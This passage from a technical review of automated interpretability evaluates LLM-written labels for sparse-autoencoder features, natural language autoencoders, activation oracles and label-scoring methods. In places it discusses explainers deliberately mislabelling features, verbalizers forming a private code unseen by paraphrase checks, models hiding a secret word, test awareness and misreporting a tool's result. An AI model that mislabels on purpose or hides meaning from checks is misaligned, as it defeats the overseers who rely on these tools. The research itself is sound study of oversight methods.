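| GPT-4o-mini (the default) | 21%, 28% | 34%, 28% | 38%, 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40%, 49% | 56%, 50% | 44%, 19% |
| GPT-5 | 39%, 49% | 54%, 47% | 35%, 19% |

The stronger explainers did better in most cases, but usually about half or more of the sentences written from their labels failed. The test is demanding because a sentence that activates the feature weakly counts as a failure. It also can't distinguish a label that is too broad from one that is wrong.

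He and colleagues also measured breadth more directly in the same study. They took pairs of features with very different directions and checked how often their labels were among the most similar 10% of all pairs. If labels had no relation to directions, this would happen 10% of the time. It happened for 15.9% of pairs with the default labels and 6.7% with Claude's. One such pair had the default labels "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". He and colleagues' own explainer described the first as HTML and CSS elements and the second as code for filling and migrating databases.

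Human annotators often name the subject of the passages and miss a grammatical pattern. Explainers sometimes do the same, but I found little evidence that they do it consistently. In Kim and colleagues' set of 233 features, labels missed a surface pattern in 16 cases and a pattern of topic, domain or tone in 11. GPT-5 also made the reverse mistake on a feature in Llama-3.1-8B by treating one particular word as a grammatical pattern. It described the feature as firing on third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence full of such verbs produced no activation, while a sentence listing invented film titles that contained the word "Hates" produced more than four times the recorded maximum.

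**Sensitivity to the prompt.** More information doesn't necessarily produce better labels. EleutherAI asked the explainer to reason step by step and gave it activation values and promoted tokens, but the scores hardly improved, and the explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. In later tests by Paulo and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning lowered the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.73, as did removing the activation values. *FADE* (2025), a study of how to evaluate labels, found that larger explainers and more examples in the prompt do help.

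These medians can conceal large changes in individual labels. In their study of unstable scores, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation came from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 means all of it. The detection results for their two models were:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| The explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
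| The random draw of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Replacing the explainer changed the scores somewhat more than rewording the label did, but drawing a new set of passages changed them far more. Someone with a limited budget would probably gain more from labelling each feature from several sets of passages than from trying several explainers on one set.

### What agreement between explainers is worth

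As with human labellers, disagreement between explainers is a good reason to look at a feature by hand, but explainers can also agree on a wrong label.

Kim and colleagues use a consensus score that runs from 0 to 1. They split each label into phrases and group phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, shared equally among its phrases. With three explainers, the score is

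`group score = (explainers in the group − 1) / 2 × total weight of the group's phrases`

`consensus = sum of the group scores / 3`

Suppose a feature fires on plural nouns, but two of three explainers write "politics" and the third writes "plural nouns". The "politics" group scores 1/2 × 2 = 1, the other group scores 0, and the consensus is 1/3. If the third explainer also writes "politics", the consensus rises to 1, the maximum, even though all three labels are wrong.

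How often this happens depends on whether the explainers make their mistakes independently. If each one mislabels 20% of features and the errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.8% of features (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the errors come from something the explainers share, all three could be wrong on as many as 20%. Explainers are often given the same passages, were trained on similar text, and all process tokens rather than letters. Delphi and the agent, for example, made the same error on features that concern output, describing the input instead. An explainer could also mislabel features on purpose, and agreement among several that did so would not be evidence that a label is correct.

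Kim and colleagues acknowledge that consensus may reflect shared biases, so they combine it with three scores for each label. This is only a partial safeguard, because their scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, is also one of the three explainers.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a tool for finding out why labelling fails across a whole SAE. It covers all 16,384 features of an SAE on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, it shows 20 passages from across the activation range, labels from Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and where those labels agree.

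Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with the tool. They first compared similar features to find concepts that the SAE had divided arbitrarily, then judged whether the labels matched the passages, and finally looked for the cause of each mismatch. In that time they assigned between 85 and 106 features each to a final category by hand. A classifier learned from their decisions and sorted the rest:

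| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels match the passages | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

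In one example of incoherent splitting, a feature fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. Each label looked accurate by itself, and Expert 1 noticed the problem only by reading the two sets of passages together.

Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, so better prompts for the explainer would not fix them. This supports the view that many features have no clean description. But the table's large numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the tool automatically rejects labels with low average scores before anyone reads them, and the researchers chose the default cutoff partly to divide the features into two roughly equal groups. The experts could move the cutoff, but a result near half and half is still partly a product of this design. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge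 that the "noisy" category may include features with several meanings and features that concern output. Such features do have a description, though a reader may not find it in 20 passages.

The classifier's decisions were also unreliable. One of the researchers checked them by hand, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, spending about eight hours categorising the 233 features that at least one expert had finished. Against these reference answers, the experts' decisions had an average F1 across the five categories of 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three experts' work gave an average F1 of 0.62, mainly because it replaced many of the classifier's decisions with human ones. The reference answers are one person's judgment and may contain errors.

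Human review was most useful for noisy features, which have no apparent pattern. A version of the tool that relied on scores alone identified only 10% of these in the reference set and classed 58% of them as well-explained. In their sessions, the experts identified 67% to 87%. But the score-only version identified 84% of the well-explained features, compared with 55% to 75% for the experts, so the experts may have been too strict.

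The consensus display could also mislead the experts. Expert 2 read it before the passages. For one feature it showed the word "missing", and Expert 2 searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. Expert 2 later looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision, as happened with two other features. The other experts formed their own guess from the passages before looking at the consensus, and Kim and colleagues saw no such effect in those experts' work.

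## When a model is trained to describe activations directly

An explainer is given only the passages a researcher chose for it. Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them. This avoids the problem of choosing examples, but the descriptions often contain invented details.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe Anthropic's version, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into English, and the reconstructor turns the English back into an activation. "Activation" here means the whole list of numbers that a layer produces for one token. The process has five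 steps:

1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record the activation `h` at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They rescale `h` to length 1.
2. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, and insert a scaled-up copy of `h` where the numbers for one word would normally go.
3. The verbalizer writes a description `z`, usually four or five short paragraphs.
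4. The reconstructor reads only `z` and produces an estimate of the activation, `AR(z)`.
5. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared distance between the estimate and the original.

`loss = average of ||h − AR(z)||²`

`variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ||h − mean activation||²)`

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to a small reconstruction error. Anthropic's NLAs reached a variance explained of 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the mean activation gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

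An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Both models therefore begin with a warm start, in which they learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text. The researchers asked Claude to identify what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this style. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

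### What the score rewards

The loss doesn't depend on whether `z` is true. A sentence helps if it moves the estimate closer to `h`, and a false sentence on the right subject can do that. For a text about Korean historical records, one description claimed that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. The text didn't mention them, but the name would still point the reconstructor towards Korean history.

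Training can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, describe a simple case in which an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly calls it horizontal rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor must give a single answer, and left and right are still equally likely, so its average squared error is 2, the same as with no description.

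Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how far reconstruction and truth can separate. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the warm start. One learned from ordinary summaries, and the other from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in each NLA's descriptions:

| Warm start | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement learning | Claims judged true, before and after |
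|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61, 0.70 | 21%, 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33, 0.68 | 0.08%, 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructs activations almost as well as the first, even though its descriptions are wrong about nearly everything. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly. An NLA warm-started on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached 0.67.

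Training removes some falsehoods. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every summary calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. A sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor, but false details that vary with the text can help it, so training puts less pressure on the model to remove them.

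### How much of the text is true

For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about the text's theme were accurate, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details were. The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models did worse. Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of these NLAs' claims. One source sentence gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

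The same descriptions are informative enough that a language model that read only the description could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A claim that the text so far doesn't support can still be true, for example when the description correctly reports a word that the model is about to write.

The studies disagree about whether models make up more claims with more training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common in three smaller open models as reconstruction improved. They propose rewarding a description for how well it helps a model remove noise from an activation instead. This reward kept most of the gain in information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

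The reconstructor is little help in finding false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the replacements clearly changed the reconstruction. This figure is a lower bound, because the method often missed information known to be in the activation, but it suggests that the reconstruction score depends mostly on the gist of the description.

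The two models can also develop a private code. If the verbalizer always writes "silver" when a mirror is red, the reconstructor can learn that "silver" means red. Dingeto found false wording that worked like this in all five standard training runs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. A separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use it. Anthropic looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and found little evidence of them. But a French translation would still call the mirror silver, so this test could miss a code made of consistent false claims. Nobody has yet shown that real NLAs use one.

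Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because these were more often true. They also warn that the verbalizer, being a full language model, could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

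### Identifying without explaining

A description of an activation can include claims about the source text, which anyone with the text can check, and claims about what the model is doing, which are much harder to check. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction is no evidence for the second kind. They imagine a description with two parts: the state responds to words like "sorry", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to recover the activation, in which case the second could be missing or false without affecting the reconstruction score. They compare this to a witness whose description of a suspect is good enough for the police to find him but doesn't establish what he did.

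Anthropic's researchers didn't rely on the score alone. They checked their main examples by other methods:

| Description | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model plans to end a couplet with "rabbit" | Change the description to "mouse" and steer the model with the difference | Steering worked about half the time |
| The model reports its own earlier answer instead of a tool's result | Trace which SAE features influenced the answer | The earlier answer had more influence |
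| The model takes an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker | Search the training data | They found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies |
| The model suspects that it is in a test | Compare tests with real use, steer the model and make prompts more realistic | Mentions of testing rose and fell as expected |

The tracing and the training data are good evidence that some descriptions explain behaviour. But that evidence comes from the other methods, as Šekrst and Geld point out, and the reconstruction score couldn't have shown which descriptions those methods would support. They are also right that the last check doesn't settle the description's wording, because a state that represented "this prompt looks artificial" would probably respond to the same changes as a belief about being tested.

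The steering experiments need a closer look. The researchers run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and add the difference to the model's activation:

`Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)`

`new h = h + α × ||h|| × Δ / ||Δ||`

Here `α` sets the strength. The researchers acknowledge that adding a "mouse" direction might make "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had planned to write "rabbit". Their other experiment avoids this problem because the edit named no number. The user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, Claude gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like a new instruction. In that case, the result would show that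 the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the original researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

Their criticism may even understate the problem with NLAs. They assume that the part of a description that identifies the activation is usually accurate, but the NLA trained on false statements could identify activations using claims that were almost all wrong. Even so, they sensibly propose listing claims about the model's purposes separately and treating each as a hypothesis until someone has edited it and tested the resulting steering vector. They concede that there may be no known answer to check against for hidden goals in a real model, where such tools are most needed.

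### Asking questions about an activation

An Activation Oracle answers a question about an activation instead of writing an open description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a model's instructions, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to give the words just before or after the activation.

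The oracles could sometimes recover information that was not in the input. In one test, researchers had trained models to hint at a secret word without revealing it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that the confidence an oracle states in words is a poor guide to whether it is right.

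An oracle may also invent an answer that the question suggests, such as deception when asked "Is this feature about deception?" When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question moved scores by about ten points in either direction. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways, but the oracles became only marginally more capable. They add that an oracle can score well by recovering the input text from the activation and answering from that, which makes it hard to tell how much the oracle has learned about the model's internal state.

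### From a whole activation to one feature

To label an SAE feature with one of these tools, a researcher rescales the feature's column of `W_dec` and inserts it in place of an activation. The describer will produce an answer, but the input is unlike anything in an NLA's training, because a real activation is roughly the sum of many features plus a constant. If 78 features fire equally strongly in perpendicular directions, and we ignore the constant, the cosine between the activation and any one of them is 1/√78, or about 0.11, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

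The verbalizer has also learned to describe a passage and its last token. A feature direction comes from no particular passage, so the verbalizer may invent one. The reader then has no source text to check the details against, and can't see whether a claim recurs in descriptions of neighbouring tokens, as a true one might. The obvious check is to look at the feature's activating examples, but the tool was meant to avoid that work.

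These tools sometimes work on unfamiliar inputs. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of a version trained to hide a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models they tested, and further training on differences improved the results. The evidence is weaker for single SAE features. Lin and Chanin got passable labels for some, but in the small test on Gemma-3-27B, labels based on such descriptions scored near chance.

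A more direct solution is to train on feature directions. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with about 45,000 features whose machine-written labels had scored above 80% on detection. Their oracle became much better at describing features but didn't beat GPT-5 mini, the explainer that worked from example passages.

### Learning from old labels

*SAEVerbalizer* trains a language model only to label feature directions. It adds a feature's direction to the model's activations at the end of a prompt, and trains the later layers to complete the phrase "The target concept is:" with the feature's Neuronpedia label. The trained model can then label the features of another SAE on the same layer without searching a corpus.

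The researchers first checked 200 random features from a Gemma-3-27B SAE by hand. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45 features, 23 had accurate labels, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

They therefore filtered the training data with a second language model, which read each label beside up to 12 of the feature's strongest examples. To qualify for training, a feature had to score at least 4 out of 5 for the consistency of its examples and for the specificity of its label. The label also had to fit at least seven of eight examples. Since the filter sees only strong examples, it can catch some errors and not others:

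| Error in the old label | Can the filter catch it? |
|---|---|
| A list of unrelated words | Yes |
| A vague label that could fit almost anything | Yes |
| "Cooking measurements", when weaker firings are on all kinds of numbers | No |
| "Starts with S", when the feature stays silent on "short" | No |
| A description of business texts, when the feature promotes talk of war | No |

Random mistakes in the surviving labels may partly cancel out over thousands of training pairs. In one case, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the new model wrote "forever", the word on which the feature fired most strongly. Consistent mistakes won't cancel out. If explainers usually describe the input when a feature concerns the output, the new model will learn to do the same.

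The main test wouldn't reveal this, because it measures agreement with other Neuronpedia labels that passed the same kind of filter. The best version agreed with 52% to 80% of them, depending on the test set, compared with 1% to 3% for the untrained model. The judge counted two labels as agreeing even if one was broader than the other or they were only closely associated. The test also left out features with no coherent pattern, which made up most of the hand-checked sample. The training data contained no such features either, so the model couldn't learn to say that there is no pattern, and it will probably give such features neat labels too.

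Agreement also fell with depth. With 12,000 training labels, the Gemma-3-27B version agreed with 48.1% of labels at layer 16 and 24.5% at layer 53 on the same type of test set. The researchers suggest that later layers leave less computation for interpreting the direction. The old labels may also contribute, because they describe when a feature fires, whereas the model receives only the direction that the feature adds to the activation. If many of Gemma's late-layer features correspond to output tokens, as Liu and Deng found in Llama-3.1-8B, some of the disagreement at layer 53 could come from labels that describe what activates a feature instead of its effect on the output.

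## Scoring a label by how well it predicts activation

A describer that agrees with Neuronpedia's labels may only be repeating their mistakes. Researchers can test a label more directly by giving it to a second language model, the scorer, which predicts where the feature fires in some text. They then compare its predictions with the real activations. This tests only the label's claim about where the feature fires, and the score depends heavily on the text they choose.

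### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the first widely used score. In their method, simulation, the scorer predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token in a passage. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions `s` and the real activations `a`:

`r = sum of (s − mean s)(a − mean a) / √(sum of (s − mean s)² × sum of (a − mean a)²)`

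The sums run over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the predictions have to match the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

Suppose a feature fires on extended deadlines, and an explainer has given it the label "time". One short passage might look like this:

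| | The | court | extended | the | deadline | to | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "time" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Predicted from "extended deadlines" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The label "time" scores 0.39 because the scorer fails to predict activation on "extended" and wrongly predicts it on "Friday". The better label scores 0.99. Adding 100 tokens of unrelated text, where the feature is inactive and the scorer predicts zero from either label, raises the score for "time" to 0.56, even though the scorer's errors are unchanged. The better label stays at 0.99.

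Most of the 2023 labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons did badly on this test. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work by Bau Lab, a university research group. The researchers also looked for directions in the same layer that were easier to describe. They repeatedly wrote a label for a direction, then adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the scorer's predictions more closely. These directions averaged 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the neurons. Some directions are evidently much easier to describe than a typical neuron, but the researchers had optimised these for the score, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-2 uses them.

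A score may be low because the label is wrong, because the scorer applied it badly, or because the neuron has no short description. A label can also score highly without describing everything that activates the neuron. OpenAI said a score of 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. Researchers usually calculate the score on a mixture of random passages and the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and this mixture contains few weak firings. This may partly explain why the high-scoring labels that Huang and colleagues tested covered only half of the strings on which the neurons fired.

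### Detection and fuzzing

Many later pipelines replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions. Paulo and colleagues argue that this suits SAE features better, because a typical feature is at zero on almost all text, so whether it fires accounts for most of the variation in its activation. They therefore treat a label as a classifier, which should accept text that activates the feature and reject text that doesn't.

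In detection, the scorer judges whole passages, while in fuzzing it judges whether the right tokens in a passage are marked. For the deadline feature, a correctly marked passage would be "the court <<extended>> the <<deadline>> to Friday", and an incorrectly marked one might be "<<the>> court extended the deadline <<to>> Friday".

Both are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B, using 100 passages for each:

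| Method | What the scorer does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Accepts or rejects each passage | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Accepts or rejects the marks in each passage | $676 |
| Simulation, all at once | Predicts every token's activation in one reading | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | Predicts each token's activation separately | $18,700 |

The form of simulation that takes less compute requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt, which companies did not provide for the leading closed models. Simulation scores also depended more on the scorer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 70B on average, but similar detection and fuzzing scores. Smaller scorers gave lower scores on all these tests, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

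EleutherAI introduced the detection and fuzzing tests in 2024. For detection, it used five activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range and 20 random passages on which the feature did not activate. For fuzzing, it used seven activating passages from each tenth, marking the tokens that activated the feature in five of them and random inactive tokens in the other two. Each test therefore had 50 examples that the scorer should accept and 20 that it should reject.

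With those numbers, a scorer that accepted everything would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy:

`balanced accuracy = (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected) / 2`

Accepting everything now gives (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, and so does rejecting everything.

The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on the word "to" only when someone moves a deadline "to" a later date, and its label is just "the word 'to'". In fuzzing, the scorer can easily tell a mark on "to" from a mark on a random token, so the label scores very well. In detection, many random passages also contain "to", and the scorer wrongly accepts them. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason.

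In EleutherAI's early fuzzing experiments, the scorer did badly at recognising incorrect marks, even though they were on random tokens. For labels written from randomly chosen passages, detection and fuzzing scores were not correlated. The average of the two had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, which suggests that simulation and the newer methods measure overlapping but different things.

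### Why broad labels score well

A detection test of the label "time" might use 50 passages about extended deadlines as positives and 50 random passages as negatives. The scorer might accept 48 of the positives, since nearly all obviously concern time, and 3 of the negatives, because they mention dates or durations. The balanced accuracy would be (0.96 + 0.94)/2, or 0.95.

Suppose the researcher then replaces the random passages with 50 that also concern time, such as train timetables, birthdays and deadlines that nobody extended. The feature is silent on all of them, but the scorer accepts 35. It has rejected only 30% of the negatives, so the score falls to (0.96 + 0.30)/2, or 0.63. The table adds invented results for a more precise label:

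| Label | Positives accepted | Random negatives accepted | Score | Close negatives accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time" | 48 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.95 | 35 of 50 | 0.63 |
| "Extended deadlines" | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.95 | 3 of 50 | 0.92 |

The two labels score the same when the negatives are random. The precise label loses five positives, perhaps because some passages express the extension indirectly, and its precision barely helps because random text is rarely about deadlines. An explainer that chose labels by this score would not favor "extended deadlines".

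Bills and colleagues credit their team member Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the labels were too broad. EleutherAI's example is a similar feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad for it, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. In simulation, a scorer given the broad label could predict activation on every "stop" and still get a high correlation. EleutherAI expects the bias to get worse as SAEs grow, because their features become more specific and a random passage is even less likely to resemble the text that activates them.

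### What a good score means in ordinary text

Even 0.95 can correspond to a label that is nearly useless for finding the text that activates a feature. The test has equal numbers of positives and negatives, whereas in ordinary text the negatives vastly outnumber the positives. If the deadline feature fires on one passage in 1,000, a million passages will include:

- 1,000 that activate the feature, of which the scorer accepts 96%, or 960;
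- 999,000 that don't, of which it accepts 6%, or 59,940.

The scorer picks out 60,900 passages, and the feature fires on 960 of them, or about 1.6%. Paulo and colleagues say a feature usually fires on fewer than one passage in 10,000. At one in 10,000, with the same hit and false alarm rates, the scorer would be right about roughly 0.16% of the passages it picked out.

This matters more when someone uses the label to predict where the feature will fire than when they use it to interpret a passage where it fired. When the feature fires, the passage usually does concern time, although the label "time" doesn't tell the reader that it is about an extended deadline. But someone who predicts from the label that the feature will fire on a passage about time will nearly always be wrong.

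A small test can't establish that the precise label avoids this problem either. If one passage in 1,000 activates the feature and the label's hit rate is 90%, its false alarm rate must be below about 0.09%, or one in 1,100, for at least half of the passages it picks out to be correct. Finding no false alarms among 50 random passages is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. Measuring a rate as low as 0.09% takes thousands of random passages, or a search for the passages most likely to cause false alarms.

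### Finding close negatives

EleutherAI looked for such counterexamples in text that activated similar features, meaning those whose decoder directions (the columns of `W_dec`) were close to that of the feature under test. Its method did not fully account for similar features firing together. For example, a passage about an extended deadline that activates a similar feature may also activate the deadline feature, which would make the passage a positive example. McCann's proposed discrimination score deals with this by requiring that only one of the two features fires.

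Ma and colleagues instead search for sentences by similarity. For the deadline feature, a similar sentence might say that a court had refused to extend a deadline. If the feature doesn't activate on it, that is strong evidence against the label "court deadlines", whereas not activating on a random sentence about cooking would be no evidence against it. They report that this kind of test exposes biases in existing labelling methods.

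Ma and colleagues also replace the single-phrase label with a structured description made up of components, which a tree-based explainer refines over several rounds. A feature that responded to both extended deadlines and postponed weddings could then have a component for each, where a single phrase might be as vague as "time" or "events". They found that both the structured format and the tree-based explainer improved the labels. However, adding components also makes it easy to cover more positives, so a structured label needs to be tested on close negatives at least as much as a short one does.

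*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives an idea of how much the choice of negatives matters. The researchers tested labels for 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight models. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, alternated as explainer and scorer. For the harder test, the researchers chose negatives on which the labeled feature did not fire but another feature with a similar decoder direction did.

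The study measured AUROC, the probability that the scorer gives a higher rating to a random positive than to a random negative. Chance is 0.5. The averages over the eight models, for standard SAEs, were:

| Explainer and scorer | Random negatives | Close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains, Mistral scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral explains, Qwen scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Close negatives removed 30% to 40% of the labels' advantage over guessing. The drop is smaller than in the deadline example, but the labels started from a lower score, and some of the negatives may have been easy because two features with similar decoder directions may respond to different text.

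The choice of negatives can also affect which SAE looks better. The same study compared standard SAEs with modified ones, trained after removing the direction that dominates the model's activations. When Mistral explained the 100 features that mattered most in GPT-2, the modified SAE scored higher than the standard one on random negatives (0.715 to 0.665) but slightly lower on close negatives (0.619 to 0.629). When Qwen was the explainer, the modified SAE scored well above the standard one on both.

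A label's score on close negatives depends on how close the negatives are, so it does not estimate how often the label is wrong in practice. Researchers have no agreed standard for closeness, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare. A low score may also reflect a fault in the feature. For example, the feature that detects tokens beginning with "s" does not activate on "short". If "short" is among the negatives, the label "starts with S" scores lower. The lower score is correct, because the label wrongly predicts activation on "short", but the explainer could avoid it only by listing an apparently arbitrary exception.

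### Separating the kinds of failure

Balanced accuracy combines missed positives and false alarms in one number, which is how "time" and "extended deadlines" could both score 0.95. *FADE*, by Puri and colleagues (2025), keeps four measures separate:

| Measure | Question | Likely result for "time" on the deadline feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Does text that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more than ordinary text? | Low, because most new text about time leaves the feature silent |
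| Responsiveness | In existing text, does the feature fire more strongly where the concept is present? | Low, for the same reason |
| Purity | Do the feature's strongest activations occur only where the concept is present? | High, because extended deadlines all concern time |
| Faithfulness | Does steering the feature put more of the concept into the model's output? | Unknown, because it depends on what the feature does |

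Low clarity and responsiveness with high purity suggest that a label is too broad. The opposite pattern suggests that it is incomplete. For example, if the label were "deadlines extended by a court", new text written from it would activate the feature, but many of the strongest activations would be on homework and tax returns. A feature with a second, unrelated meaning would produce the same pattern, so someone would still have to read the passages to tell whether the label was too narrow or the feature was polysemantic.

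Clarity and responsiveness can also differ. A language model asked to write about extended deadlines will probably produce obvious examples, such as a teacher giving a class another week. Existing text also includes indirect examples, such as the line "Monday is fine too" in an email. A feature that fires only on the obvious examples could have high clarity but lower responsiveness.

Faithfulness tests a label's claim about how the model uses a feature, which the other three measures don't test. The feature that makes Gemma-2-9B produce words about reputation had a detection score of only 0.6, so its label might do well on faithfulness and poorly on the other three. Paulo and colleagues have a separate intervention score for features of this kind.

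### Do scorers agree with people?

These methods use a language model in place of a human reader, so researchers have checked whether the two agree. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well labels fitted particular passages, on a scale from 1 (not related) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The ratings covered 81 labels and 700 passages. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the average human rating and each automatic score:

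| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal measures whether reading the label makes the activating text easier for a language model to predict. Embedding, the comparison of meanings that Parkhamchuk and Payne also used, is the cheapest method at about $50 for 100,000 features. But its weak correlation makes it better for rough sorting than for judging individual labels. The human ratings are also limited, because they measure how well a label fits a given passage and don't directly count other passages the label would wrongly include.

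Jin and colleagues report much higher agreement between human annotators and their scorer, GPT-5-mini. Three annotators repeated the whole process on 30 features. For each feature, each annotator read the activating passages, wrote a label and predicted whether the feature would fire on each of 15 new passages. On average, 97.3% of an annotator's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's, which leaves about 12 disagreements per person. Individual rates ranged from 96.7% to 97.8%.

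The figure shows that people and GPT-5-mini make similar predictions after seeing the same examples. Since the annotators wrote their own labels, it doesn't show that people and the model interpret the same label in the same way. Most of the predictions may also have been easy. In the test that Jin and colleagues print, the label is about round or circular shapes. Nine of the 15 passages have nothing to do with shapes, and five plainly describe something round. The only tricky passage mentions the "eleventh round" of a competition. On a set like this, two people could have noticeably different labels in mind and still agree on at least 14 passages.

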